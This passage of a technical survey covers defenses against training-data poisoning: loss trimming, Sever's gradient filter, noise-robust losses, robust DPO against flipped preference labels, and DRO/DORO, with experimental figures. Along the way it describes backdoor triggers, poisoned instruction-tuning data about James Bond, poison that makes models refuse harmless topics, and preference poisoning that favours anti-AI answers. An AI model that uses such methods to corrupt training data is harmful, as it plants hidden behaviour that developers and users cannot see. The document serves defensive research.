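A linear model can't fit both the clean data and contradictory poison, but a deep network often can, so by the end of training its loss on a mislabelled image may be as low as on any other. But Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, observed that networks fit the clean examples sooner. Their method ranks the examples by loss early in training, keeps the share with the lowest loss, and retrains on those from new random parameters. After several short rounds, the defender trains fully on the remaining examples.

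Shen and Sanghavi prove that iterative trimming recovers the clean model under these conditions:

- The model is linear in a fixed set of features, and its loss is the squared error.
- The attacker has corrupted only the outputs y, in any way at all, and left the inputs alone.
- Every large enough subset of the data varies in all feature directions, so that no direction depends on a handful of examples.
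- The share of clean examples exceeds a certain threshold, which depends on how evenly the features vary.
- The defender keeps a smaller share than the true clean share.

Each round then at least halves the distance between the estimated parameters and the true ones, apart from an error proportional to the ordinary noise in the data. The estimate converges to the true parameters if there is no noise, but otherwise some error remains however much data the defender collects. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* later analysed the same kind of algorithm for other models with corrupted labels. Its guarantee for binomial regression, where the output is a count of successes, matches the best known.

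The second condition is the important one for poisoning, because it rules out both clean-label poison and backdoors.

In experiments, the method recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. "Systematic" means that the mislabelled images in a class all have the same wrong label. The last column gives the accuracy from training on only the correctly labelled images.

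| Wrong labels | Correct labels | Ordinary training | Iterative trimming | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 90% | 86.63 | 90.00 | 91.74 |
| Systematic | 70% | 73.47 | 87.08 | 90.72 |
| Systematic | 60% | 62.03 | 81.01 | 90.14 |
| Random | 90% | 86.13 | 90.33 | 91.74 |
| Random | 70% | 73.60 | 88.23 | 90.72 |
| Random | 50% | 64.74 | 82.51 | 89.26 |
| Random | 30% | 49.58 | 64.74 | 85.78 |

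The defender again knew the true share of clean data, because the share to keep was always set five percentage points below it. In further tests on a small sample of MNIST digits, a worse guess could leave accuracy lower than with no defense. When only 30% of the labels were correct, keeping 25% of the data raised accuracy from 80.87% to 84.54%, but keeping 15% lowered it to 68.00%. When 90% were correct and the errors were systematic, keeping 75% gave 90.62%, compared with 92.35% for no defense.

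Shen and Sanghavi also tried the method on backdoors. They took images from one class, added an X-shaped or L-shaped mark, and labelled them as another class. The poison made up 5% of the target class, which is 250 images, or 0.5% of CIFAR-10. The defender dropped 2% of the data, four times the amount of poison. In four such attacks, the success rate fell from 96.3–98.1% to 0.1–1.3%, and clean accuracy stayed near 90%. The method performed poorly unless the defender stopped the early rounds of training well before the network had learned the trigger.

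These figures match the best published results for backdoor defenses of this type, but the attack is easy for this defense to detect. A picture of a bird with the trigger and the label "horse" has a high loss until the network learns the trigger, while a picture of a horse with the same trigger and label may not. An attacker who expects the highest-loss examples to be dropped can also design poison that keeps its loss low.

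### Why Sever looks at gradients

In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) argue that loss is the wrong score for identifying poison, because coordinated outliers may shift the model during training until it fits them better than it fits the real data.

One of their attacks on linear regression makes this concrete. The squared loss on an example is ½(w·x − y)², where w is the vector of weights, and its gradient is (w·x − y)x. The attacker adds m identical outliers to n clean examples:

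$$x_{bad} = \frac{1}{\beta m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i, \qquad y_{bad} = -\beta$$

The model w = 0 is useless because it predicts 0 for everything. At w = 0, the gradients of the clean examples add up to −Σ y_i x_i. Each of the m outliers has the gradient βx_bad, and together these add up to +Σ y_i x_i. The two sums cancel, so training on the poisoned data settles at w = 0.

At that point the loss is β²/2 on each outlier and y_i²/2 on each clean example. The attacker can therefore choose a β small enough that the outliers have a lower loss than most of the clean examples, and a defender who trims by loss will throw away clean examples. But each outlier's gradient is n/m times as long as the average of the clean gradients, and all the outliers' gradients point the same way.

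A filter that removes the longest gradients isn't enough. If clean gradients vary by about σ in each of d directions, a typical one has a length of about σ√d, which is large when the model has thousands of parameters. Poison whose gradients are no longer than that can still push the model steadily in one direction. Along that direction, however, the clean gradients vary only by about σ, so the poison stands out. Sever finds the direction from the data:

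1. The defender trains the model as usual on the current data.
2. The defender computes each example's gradient g_i at the trained parameters and subtracts the average gradient ḡ.
3. The defender finds the unit vector v along which these differences vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the differences.
4. Each example gets the score ((g_i − ḡ)·v)². The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and starts again.

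Sever's guarantee holds even if an attacker inspects the data and then replaces a fraction ρ of the examples, including their inputs and labels. It assumes that, for all parameter values, the gradients of the clean examples vary by no more than σ in any direction and their average is close to the population average. With a probability of at least 90%, Sever then returns parameters at which the slope of the true clean loss is at most proportional to σ√ρ, plus any slope that ordinary training leaves. Unlike the error of most simple filters, this bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

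A nearly flat point is close to the best solution for convex losses, such as those of linear models, but it may not be for a deep network, where it is also hard to check whether the clean gradients meet the assumption at every setting. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often vary strongly in a few directions, which makes σ large and the guarantee weak. Like the bound for ordinary adversarial training, the guarantee concerns average loss, so it does not bound the loss on a single chosen target.

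The main test used spam from the Enron email collection, with 4,137 training messages and 5,116 features. The researchers tried 96 settings of an attack designed in other work to get past common outlier filters, and recorded the worst result for each defense. With 1% poison, Sever's worst error was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the baselines, which included trimming by loss and by gradient length. The error on clean data was 3%.

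With 3% poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. After the first fit, the model still classified some of the poison correctly, so those messages had a gradient of zero and a low score. They stood out only after Sever had removed others. Adding a third round of filtering to the original two brought the error down to 7.4% or less for all six attacks that had caused trouble. In a regression test on drug data with 10% poison, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the baselines did worse than no filtering because they removed mainly good data.

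Sever was therefore clearly better than trimming by loss on these problems, even when the researchers picked the attack settings that hurt it most. But they didn't design a new attack against Sever's scores, and they used the true poison fraction to decide how many examples to remove.

### Language models

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of loss-based filtering on a language model. The attacker added 100 mislabelled examples that taught a model with 3 billion parameters to treat any text about James Bond as positive. The defender trained the model for two epochs, ranked the examples by loss and removed the top 6.3%, which included half of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the model misclassified negative texts about James Bond 35.2% of the time, down from 92.8%, and its validation accuracy was 3.0% lower.

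The ranking depends heavily on when the defender measures the loss. After six epochs, the model had learned the poison, and the defender would have had to remove 53.2% of the data to catch half of the poison. Before any fine-tuning, when the loss was high on everything, the figure was 22.4%. Shen and Sanghavi found much the same with early stopping, but a real defender has no labelled poison to help choose the right time. The attack also made the poison easier to filter, because Wan and colleagues had chosen mislabelled texts to which a similar model assigned low probability.

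Some poison is easy for a model to fit from the start, without any effort by the attacker. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) studies fine-tuning data that teach a model to refuse harmless requests about a chosen group or topic. Models that have had safety training can already produce refusals, and a refusal needs only a different opening phrase, so training on the poisoned answers changes the model very little. In tests where ten parties trained a model jointly and two of them were malicious, four defenses that screen out unusual model updates all failed, and the model still refused at least 91% of requests about the chosen topic. Ranking examples by loss would probably miss much of this poison too. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) found that filters that score quality instead of loss remove openly harmful examples, but that the high-scoring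 examples that remain can still weaken a model's safety training.

Most of what a loss filter removes is valid. Wan and colleagues had about 500 examples for each of ten tasks, so roughly five in six of the examples they dropped were clean. Correct answers to unusual questions and wrong answers to common ones both have a high loss because little else in the data resembles them. If a dialect or a rare disease appears in only a few examples, trimming may remove all of them with little effect on average accuracy. Some training objectives give high-loss examples more weight for this reason. But high-loss examples are sometimes just bad data. In Sever's drug experiment, every filter improved on the clean-data result when there was very little poison, apparently because the original data contained natural outliers.

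Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, trim without using the loss at all. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which a person has marked as better. The attacker swaps the marks on some pairs. For a simple class of models, whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed list of features ψ, swapping a pair always changes its gradient by the same amount, whatever the current parameters. The size of that change is

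$$s = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x,\,y_{better}) - \psi(x,\,y_{worse})\rVert$$

where β is a constant that controls how closely the trained model must stay to its starting point. The defender can compute s before training, and the attacker can't alter it by swapping the answers. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest s. A softer version keeps them with reduced weight. The defender makes no attempt to work out which pairs are poisoned and removes those that would do the most damage if they were.

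In the main test, the attacker swapped 30% of 160,000 pairs, and Yang and colleagues measured how far each model diverged from one trained on the clean pairs. When the attacker swapped the pairs with the largest s, Trim-K cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. This is the best case for the defense, because it removes the pairs that the attacker prefers. Against an attacker who chose swaps to steer the model towards a particular behaviour, both versions needed an added penalty on large parameter changes. With that penalty, Trim-K's divergence was 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

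The theory covers only these linear models, and the main tests used 384 fixed text features instead of a full language model. The defender also has to guess K. The guarantee fails if K is smaller than the number of swapped pairs, and a K that is too large discards clean data. When the attacker swapped less than 20% of the pairs, the defense could distort the model more than the attack did.

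## Do losses designed for mislabelled data resist deliberate poisoning?

Large datasets contain many accidental labelling mistakes, and researchers have designed noise-robust loss functions to limit the damage. Unlike a trimmed loss, a noise-robust loss keeps every example, but it gives less influence to those whose label the model assigns a low probability. The defender doesn't need to know how much of the data is bad. These losses work well against random mistakes, and in one experiment they stopped some simple backdoors. Their guarantees don't cover wrong labels that an attacker has chosen, and there is little reason to expect the losses to stop clean-label poison.

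### Why improbable labels dominate cross-entropy

Let p be the probability that a classifier gives to an example's label. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla(-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

The factor 1/p is 100 when p = 0.01 and about 1.1 when p = 0.9. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. When p is close to zero, changing the label's score hardly changes p, which cancels part of the difference in 1/p. Cross-entropy therefore pushes up the label's score with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.99 when p = 0.01 and 0.10 when p = 0.9.

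This is useful on clean data because training concentrates on what the model hasn't learned yet. But a mislabelled picture also has a low p, so it keeps influencing training at nearly full strength until the model starts to memorise it.

### The symmetry condition

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, give a condition under which random mistakes don't change the best classifier. A loss is symmetric if, for any input and any classifier, its values over all k possible labels add up to the same constant C:

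$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ell\big(F(x),\, j\big) = C$$

Suppose that a fraction η of the labels are wrong, and that each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1 classes. Let R be a classifier's expected loss with the right labels and R_η its expected loss with the noisy ones. When a label is wrong, the losses on all the wrong labels add up to C minus the loss on the right one, so

$$R_\eta = (1-\eta)R + \frac{\eta}{k-1}\,(C-R) = \frac{\eta C}{k-1} + \Big(1-\frac{\eta k}{k-1}\Big)R$$

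The noisy loss is a constant plus a multiple of the clean loss. If the noise rate η is below (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of classes, the multiple is positive, so the same classifier minimises both losses. With ten classes, the limit is 90%. Below that limit, the right label is still more common than any single wrong one.

Mean absolute error (MAE) meets the condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. If the model gives the labelled class probability p, the loss is 2 − 2p. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the losses over all k labels always add up to 2k − 2. Cross-entropy doesn't meet the condition, because its sum grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. When Ghosh and colleagues randomly corrupted 60% of the MNIST training labels, a network trained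 with MAE still reached 97.99% accuracy, compared with 58.88% for cross-entropy.

However, MAE trains slowly. It pushes up the label's score with a strength of 2p(1 − p), which is almost zero when p is small. A network with 100 classes starts with p at about 0.01 for every example, whether or not its label is correct, so MAE gives about 2% of the push that cross-entropy would. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) trained a network with MAE on clean CIFAR-100 images for 2,000 epochs, and its accuracy never exceeded 38.29%, whereas cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven epochs.

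### Generalized and symmetric cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross-entropy (GCE) lies between the two:

$$\ell_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

At q = 1 this is 1 − p, which is half of MAE. When q is close to zero, p^q is approximately 1 + q log p, so the loss approaches −log p, the ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \ell_q = -p^{\,q-1}\,\nabla p = p^q \,\nabla(-\log p)$$

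GCE therefore multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by p^q. The table shows the effect for q = 0.7, the value Zhang and Sabuncu used in their main experiments.

| Probability of the label, p | Push from cross-entropy | Share that GCE keeps | Push from GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 20% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 62% | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 93% | 0.09 |

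Cross-entropy produces a gradient on the label's logit about ten times as large when the model assigns that label a probability of 0.01 as when it assigns 0.9. With generalized cross-entropy (GCE), the gradient at 0.01 is less than half the gradient at 0.9, and the examples the model is undecided about have the most influence.

Zhang and Sabuncu also tested a truncated version. It gives every example with p at or below 0.5 the same constant loss, so these examples contribute no gradient. This amounts to trimming with a fixed probability threshold instead of a fixed share of the data. The results below are percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. In the systematic case, they relabelled some trucks as cars, birds as planes and deer as horses, and swapped the labels of some cats and dogs.

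| Loss | 40% random errors | 80% random errors | 40% systematic errors in the affected classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.88 | 53.82 | 80.11 |
| MAE | 67.00 | 38.63 | 45.52 |
| GCE | 87.13 | 64.07 | 76.74 |
| Truncated GCE | 87.62 | 67.92 | 82.28 |

GCE is clearly better than cross-entropy when the errors are random but worse with systematic errors at a 40% rate. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network may become confident in the wrong label when two classes look alike. GCE would then give the mislabelled examples a high weight, as it does clean ones. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) later reported a larger gap for the same kind of errors, with 58.79% accuracy for GCE and 74.98% for cross-entropy. This suggests that GCE may be a poor defense against poisoning, since an attacker has good reason to make the errors systematic.

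Symmetric cross-entropy takes a different route. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, observed that with 40% random errors, cross-entropy learned some classes of CIFAR-10 well but reached only about 60% accuracy on the hardest one. They added a second term, reverse cross-entropy, in which the model's probabilities and the label change places. The logarithm of zero would make this term infinite, so they replace it with a negative constant A. The loss becomes

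$$-\alpha \log p \;+\; \beta\,|A|\,(1-p)$$

where α and β set the balance. The second term is proportional to MAE, as *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) points out, so it is symmetric. With this loss, accuracy on the weakest class rose to about 75%.

The first term, cross-entropy with weight α, is the drawback for a defender against poisoning. The push on the label's score is (1 − p)(α + β|A|p), so an example at p = 0.01 still pushes about as hard as it would under that term alone. The added term increases the push from examples on which the model partly agrees with the label, but does not reduce the push from the others. How much this helps depends on the settings. In the 2023 comparison, with 40% random errors on CIFAR-100, symmetric cross-entropy reached 42.98% accuracy, slightly below ordinary cross-entropy at 43.78% and far below GCE at 61.94%.

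### How attackers break the assumptions

The proof for uniform noise assumes that labels are wrong at random, regardless of the input, and that the inputs are genuine. Every kind of poisoning violates at least one of these assumptions.

An attacker who flips labels decides which inputs to mislabel. The theory does allow some variation: Ghosh and colleagues extend it to error rates that differ between inputs, as long as the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes and the rate stays below (k − 1)/k for every input. If the best classifier has a clean loss of ρ, the classifier learned from noisy labels then has a clean loss of at most

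$$\frac{\rho}{1-\dfrac{k\,\eta_{max}}{k-1}}$$

where η_max is the highest error rate for any input. With ten classes, this is 2.25ρ if the worst rate is 50% and 9ρ if it is 80%. At 90% there is no bound at all.

Suppose an attacker labels every black cat in the training set "dog". Only 1% of all labels may be wrong, but the error rate for black cats is 100%, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The false labels are also consistent with one another, unlike random errors. A network can learn "black cats are dogs" as a rule, and as it does, p rises and GCE restores the weight of the poisoned examples. The examples about James Bond that Wan and colleagues planted followed the same pattern, with all of them labelled "positive".

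Backdoor triggers violate the second assumption as well, because the attacker has altered the inputs. The theorem concerns loss on clean data, where the trigger never appears, so a model can have the lowest possible clean loss and still give the attacker's output whenever the trigger is present. A noise-robust loss can help in practice if the model initially assigns the false labels low probability, because the loss then gives the poisoned examples less influence on training. But a conspicuous trigger can be so easy to learn that the poisoned examples soon have a lower loss than the clean ones. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes defenses that treat low loss as a sign of poisoning, which is the opposite of what GCE assumes.

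Clean-label poison has no wrong labels, so the noise rate η is zero and the theorem shows only that clean labels are harmless. It doesn't cover changes to the pixels. A poisoned image that still looks like its class will usually have a high p, and at p = 0.9 GCE keeps 93% of its gradient. Gradient matching also depends on the direction of the poison's gradients, and multiplying one image's gradient by p^q shrinks it without changing its direction. The weighting could change the direction of the sum over all the poisoned images, but an attacker who knows the loss can include the same weights when making the poison.

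### Tests against backdoors

Most of the evidence for these losses, even in recent work, comes from labelling mistakes. For example, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general way to make any loss symmetric and tests the resulting losses on random, systematic and naturally occurring label errors.

*Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* compares cross-entropy, GCE and its proposed dynamics-aware loss (DAL) under backdoor attacks. The attacker added a trigger, either local or global, to 100 random training images (0.2% of the data) and changed their labels to a target class. DAL raises q during training until it reaches 1.5. This lets the model learn freely at first, when it is mainly fitting correct labels, and makes the loss stricter later. Once q exceeds 1, the loss favours examples whose labels already have high probability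 under the model, even more strongly than MAE does. DAL also adds a term that rewards confidence in the model's current top prediction.

The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs. The accuracy column covers both triggers.

| Data | Loss | Attack success, local trigger | Attack success, global trigger | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 99.91 | 68.16 | 93.4–93.5 |
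| CIFAR-10 | GCE | 0.68 | 38.55 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAL | 0.23 | 29.50 | 92.3–92.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 96.07 | 49.36 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | GCE | 98.84 | 29.45 | 71.3–71.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | DAL | 0.40 | 16.95 | 72.1–72.2 |

On CIFAR-10, GCE almost eliminated the local trigger and lowered accuracy by about one point, far less than adversarial training usually does. On CIFAR-100, the same loss had no effect on the same trigger. One possible reason is that a class has 5,000 training images in CIFAR-10 but only 500 in CIFAR-100, so 100 poisoned images make up a much larger share of the target class in CIFAR-100. The choice of q may also matter. The best value for random noise was 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. If the backdoor test used the same values, GCE kept 4% of the gradient at p = 0.01 on CIFAR-100 but only 1.6% on CIFAR-10.

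DAL stopped the local trigger on both datasets, but neither loss reliably stopped the global one. The attack also favoured the defense. Because the attacker chose images at random and relabelled them, a partly trained network would have assigned most of the false labels a low probability. The attacker made no attempt to avoid this, and the experiment included no clean-label poison. A defender would also have trouble choosing q, because the usual guide, accuracy on held-out data, doesn't show whether a backdoor has survived.

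### Correcting for noise in preference data

Wrong labels are also a problem for DPO, which trains language models on human preferences. If y_w is the answer marked as better and y_l is the other one, the DPO loss is a cross-entropy with two classes:

$$\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

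Here π is the model in training, π_ref is its starting point, and σ is the logistic function. The margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. As with ordinary cross-entropy, pairs whose label conflicts with the model's prediction have the most influence.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that chance has swapped the marks on a known fraction η of the pairs, with η below one half. Its loss, robust DPO, subtracts the expected effect of the swaps:

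$$\ell_{robust}(m) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(m) - \eta\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\eta} = \ell(m) - \frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}\,m$$

The second form follows because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m. If the swaps are random, the expected value of this loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on the clean pairs, because swapping a pair turns m into −m and the unwanted terms cancel when averaged over swapped and unswapped pairs.

Whereas GCE reduces the influence of suspicious examples, robust DPO pushes harder on every pair, including the swapped ones, and relies on the errors cancelling across the dataset. Conservative DPO, an older heuristic, pushes less hard on each pair. It treats each mark as possibly wrong and minimises (1 − η)ℓ(m) + ηℓ(−m), which equals ℓ(m) + ηm and so penalises large margins. In the 2024 tests with noisy preferences, answers from robust DPO won significantly more comparisons than those from ordinary or conservative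 DPO, including with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and GPT-4 as the judge.

What happens if an attacker chooses the swaps? For the linear models that Yang and colleagues study, swapping a pair adds βv to its gradient, where v is the difference between the features of the better and worse answers. Let v̄ be the average of v over all the clean pairs, and let a be the sum of v over the swapped pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. The swaps then shift the ordinary DPO gradient by βa. Substituting the corrected loss gives a shift of

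$$\frac{\beta\,(a - \eta\,\bar v)}{1-2\eta}$$

If pairs are swapped at random, a is approximately ηv̄ and the shift disappears. But an attacker can choose pairs for which a is quite different, and the correction then magnifies the shift that remains. Suppose the swapped pairs have twice the average effect, so that a = 2ηv̄. With 10% of pairs swapped, the correction still reduces the shift, from 0.2βv̄ to 0.125βv̄. With 30% swapped, it increases the shift from 0.6βv̄ to 0.75βv̄, even though the defender knows exactly how many pairs are false.

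A test on a real language model is consistent with this. Jian and Yang (*TPO*, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model on preference pairs, some with swapped labels, and measured how often it preferred the right answer on clean test pairs. When the swaps were random, robust DPO did best. When the attacker swapped the pairs that a reward model rated most clear-cut, Dr.DPO, another robust variant, did well at low poisoning rates, and Jian and Yang's own method beat all the others at higher rates. Every method lost accuracy as more pairs were swapped.

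Part of Jian and Yang's loss resembles conservative DPO. It adds a penalty of ρ times any positive margin, which gives each pair a finite target margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.9 for ρ = 0.05. The penalty may explain the better results at high poisoning rates, but the method also perturbs the prompts and reweights groups of examples, and the test doesn't separate these effects. The attacker chose pairs by their margin under the reward model, without trying to defeat any particular loss.

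Attackers can change the marks on existing pairs or add new pairs, a distinction made in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025). A correction for swapped marks has no basis when pairs are added, because the attacker wrote the answers and there may be no original preference to restore. In one experiment from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the pairs favoured an answer with a negative stance towards AI over a similar answer without one. After ordinary DPO, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model, although both had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in more than 98% of the poisoned training pairs. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports much higher success with poisoned preferences for a model that handles images and text. In one task, its attack succeeded 79.8% of the time while clean accuracy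 was 86.0%. With 8% of the data poisoned, the attack remained effective through all five epochs of DPO training.

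## Should training concentrate on the worst-fitted examples or discard them?

Trimmed losses discard the examples that the model fits worst, and noise-robust losses reduce the influence of such examples. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives them more weight, often to protect rare groups, which a model tends to fit badly because it sees few examples of them. Researchers call all these methods robust, despite their opposite effects. A defender who wants to keep out poison and also serve rare groups has to know which badly fitted examples are legitimate, and can't determine that from the training data alone.

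### Training for the worst case

DRO looks for the model that does best under the least favourable of many similar datasets:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(P)} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(F(x,\theta),\,y)\big]$$

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the maximum expected loss over 𝒰(P), a set of distributions close to the training data distribution P. A trimmed loss replaces that maximization with a second minimization. The same contrast appears in the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

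Versions of DRO differ in what counts as close. In the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) version, Q may give an example up to 1/α times its normal weight. The worst such Q puts all its weight on the worst-fitted share α of the data, so the defender minimises the average loss on that share:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0) \Big\}$$

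Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i, and the best η is the loss that separates the worst-fitted share α of the examples from the rest. No group that makes up at least α of the data can have a higher average loss than this worst-fitted share, so the defender can protect every such group without knowing which examples belong to it.

For the six numbers from the discussion of trimming (9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 30), minimising the largest squared error gives an estimate of 19.5, halfway between 9 and 30. Minimising the average over the worst half gives 16.33. The plain mean is 13.33, and trimming one number gives 10. If the 30 is poison, DRO is the worst choice. But if it is a genuine measurement from a rare group, the trimmed estimate has a squared error of 400 on that group, compared with about 110 for the DRO estimate of 19.5.

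In Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the worst-case distribution can differ from the training data in the examples themselves as well as their weights. The Wasserstein distance between two datasets is the smallest average distance that the examples in one must move to turn it into the other. The defender prepares for every distribution within a distance r of the training data. Adversarial training is similar, but it limits how far each example can move rather than the average.

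### Dropping a few examples before applying DRO

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that distributionally robust optimization (DRO) could do worse than ordinary training even on the groups it is supposed to protect. They trained a small network on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Two versions of DRO had lower accuracy than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training while the loss fell steadily.

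The researchers then removed the 1,000 examples with the highest loss, 200 at a time, and DRO became accurate and stable. When they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO deteriorated badly, while ordinary training got only slightly worse. The second test is better evidence, because removing the highest-loss fifth of the data probably also removes some unusual but valid examples.

Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), combines the two approaches in every training step:

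1. The defender computes the loss on each example in a batch.
2. The defender sets aside the share κ with the highest losses.
3. The defender applies DRO to the rest and updates the model.

With a batch of 200, κ = 1% and α = 10%, the CVaR version ignores the two worst-fitted examples and trains on about 20 of the next worst. The defender ranks the examples again in each batch, so none is permanently discarded. On the six numbers, dropping one and then minimising the largest remaining error gives 10.

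The table shows accuracy on the worst-served group, in percent. COMPAS had four overlapping groups, defined by race and sex, while CelebA and CivilComments had 16 groups each. The CelebA task is to predict whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and the CivilComments task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. The χ² version of DRO limits the squared changes in the weights instead of the largest weight.

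| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.83 | 53.94 | 64.62 |
| CVaR | 68.22 | 66.44 | 63.90 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.11 | 72.17 | 68.00 |
| χ² | 67.32 | 67.76 | 65.55 |
| χ² with DORO | 69.22 | 68.33 | 67.19 |

DORO beat the matching version of DRO every time, though several of the gaps are within the margin of error. DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 points with CVaR to 4.0 with DORO, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training. Protecting the worst-served group lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.01% with ordinary training to 82.18% with the χ² version of DORO.

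A defender using DORO doesn't need group labels for the training data, but Zhai and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose the final model. They also tried to choose it without those labels, but none of the methods they tried was satisfactory. The flaws in their datasets occurred naturally, so the results don't show how DORO performs against an attacker.

### What DORO guarantees

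The theory does allow for an attacker. Suppose that at most a share κ of the training data comes from an arbitrary source, and that the root-mean-square loss on clean data never exceeds σ. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for every group that makes up at least α of the clean data,

$$\text{average loss of the group} \;\le\; \max\left\{\, 3\,L_{DORO},\;\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}} \,\right\}$$

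where L_DORO is the CVaR version of the DORO loss on the contaminated data.

Training can lower the first term but not the second, which grows as the group gets smaller and is often too large for the bound to be useful. Even without the theorem, the limit on σ implies that no such group can have an average loss above σ/√α. The theorem improves on this only if κ/(1−κ) is less than α/9, so the poison has to be less than about a ninth the size of the smallest group. In CelebA the smallest group was about 0.8% of the data, and DORO worked best with κ = 0.5%, so the theorem does not improve on the simpler bound there, although DORO did help in practice.

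Zhai and colleagues also prove that a better method couldn't remove the problem entirely, because any method that uses only the contaminated data has a worst-case error in the CVaR loss of at least the order of σ√κ.

DORO's theory describes the minimum of its objective, but Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that nobody has proved that DORO's algorithm comes close to that minimum.

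*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds DORO's filter to a smoother form of DRO. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) adapts this approach to models that predict how long patients will live. In a standard survival model, each patient's loss depends on which other patients were still under observation, so the defender can't simply rank patients by loss. The method instead learns one set of weights that reduces the influence of likely outliers and a second that concentrates on the hardest remaining cases.

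### Outliers and Wasserstein distance

Even a single outlier can ruin Wasserstein DRO. In the six-number example, an attacker who replaces a clean 10 with 30 moves the dataset by 20/6, or 3.33, and one who replaces it with 2,010 moves the dataset by 333. The defender would then need a huge r to cover the clean data, and the model would have to be trained against implausibly large shifts.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, use a distance that leaves out the share κ of the data that costs most to move, an idea from Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2021), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*. With κ = 1/6, the distance in the example is zero however large the false number is. The defender then solves

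$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\substack{Q \in \mathcal{G} \\ W^{\kappa}(Q,\,P) \le r}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(F(x,\theta),\,y)\big]$$

W^κ is the new distance, and 𝒢 is the set of distributions with limited spread. Without that limit, the worst-case Q could place a share κ of the data arbitrarily far away, because the distance ignores that share. In practice, the defender estimates the centre of the data with a trimmed mean and limits the spread around it.

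If the clean data have d dimensions and a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the extra loss compared with the best model is at most proportional to

$$\Lambda\,\big(r + \sqrt{d\,\kappa}\big)$$

where Λ is the greatest rate at which the best model's loss changes as the data move. No method can improve on this in general, apart from constants. With 1% poison, √(dκ) is 1 for 100 dimensions and 10 for 10,000. If the loss depends on only k combinations of the features, k replaces d.

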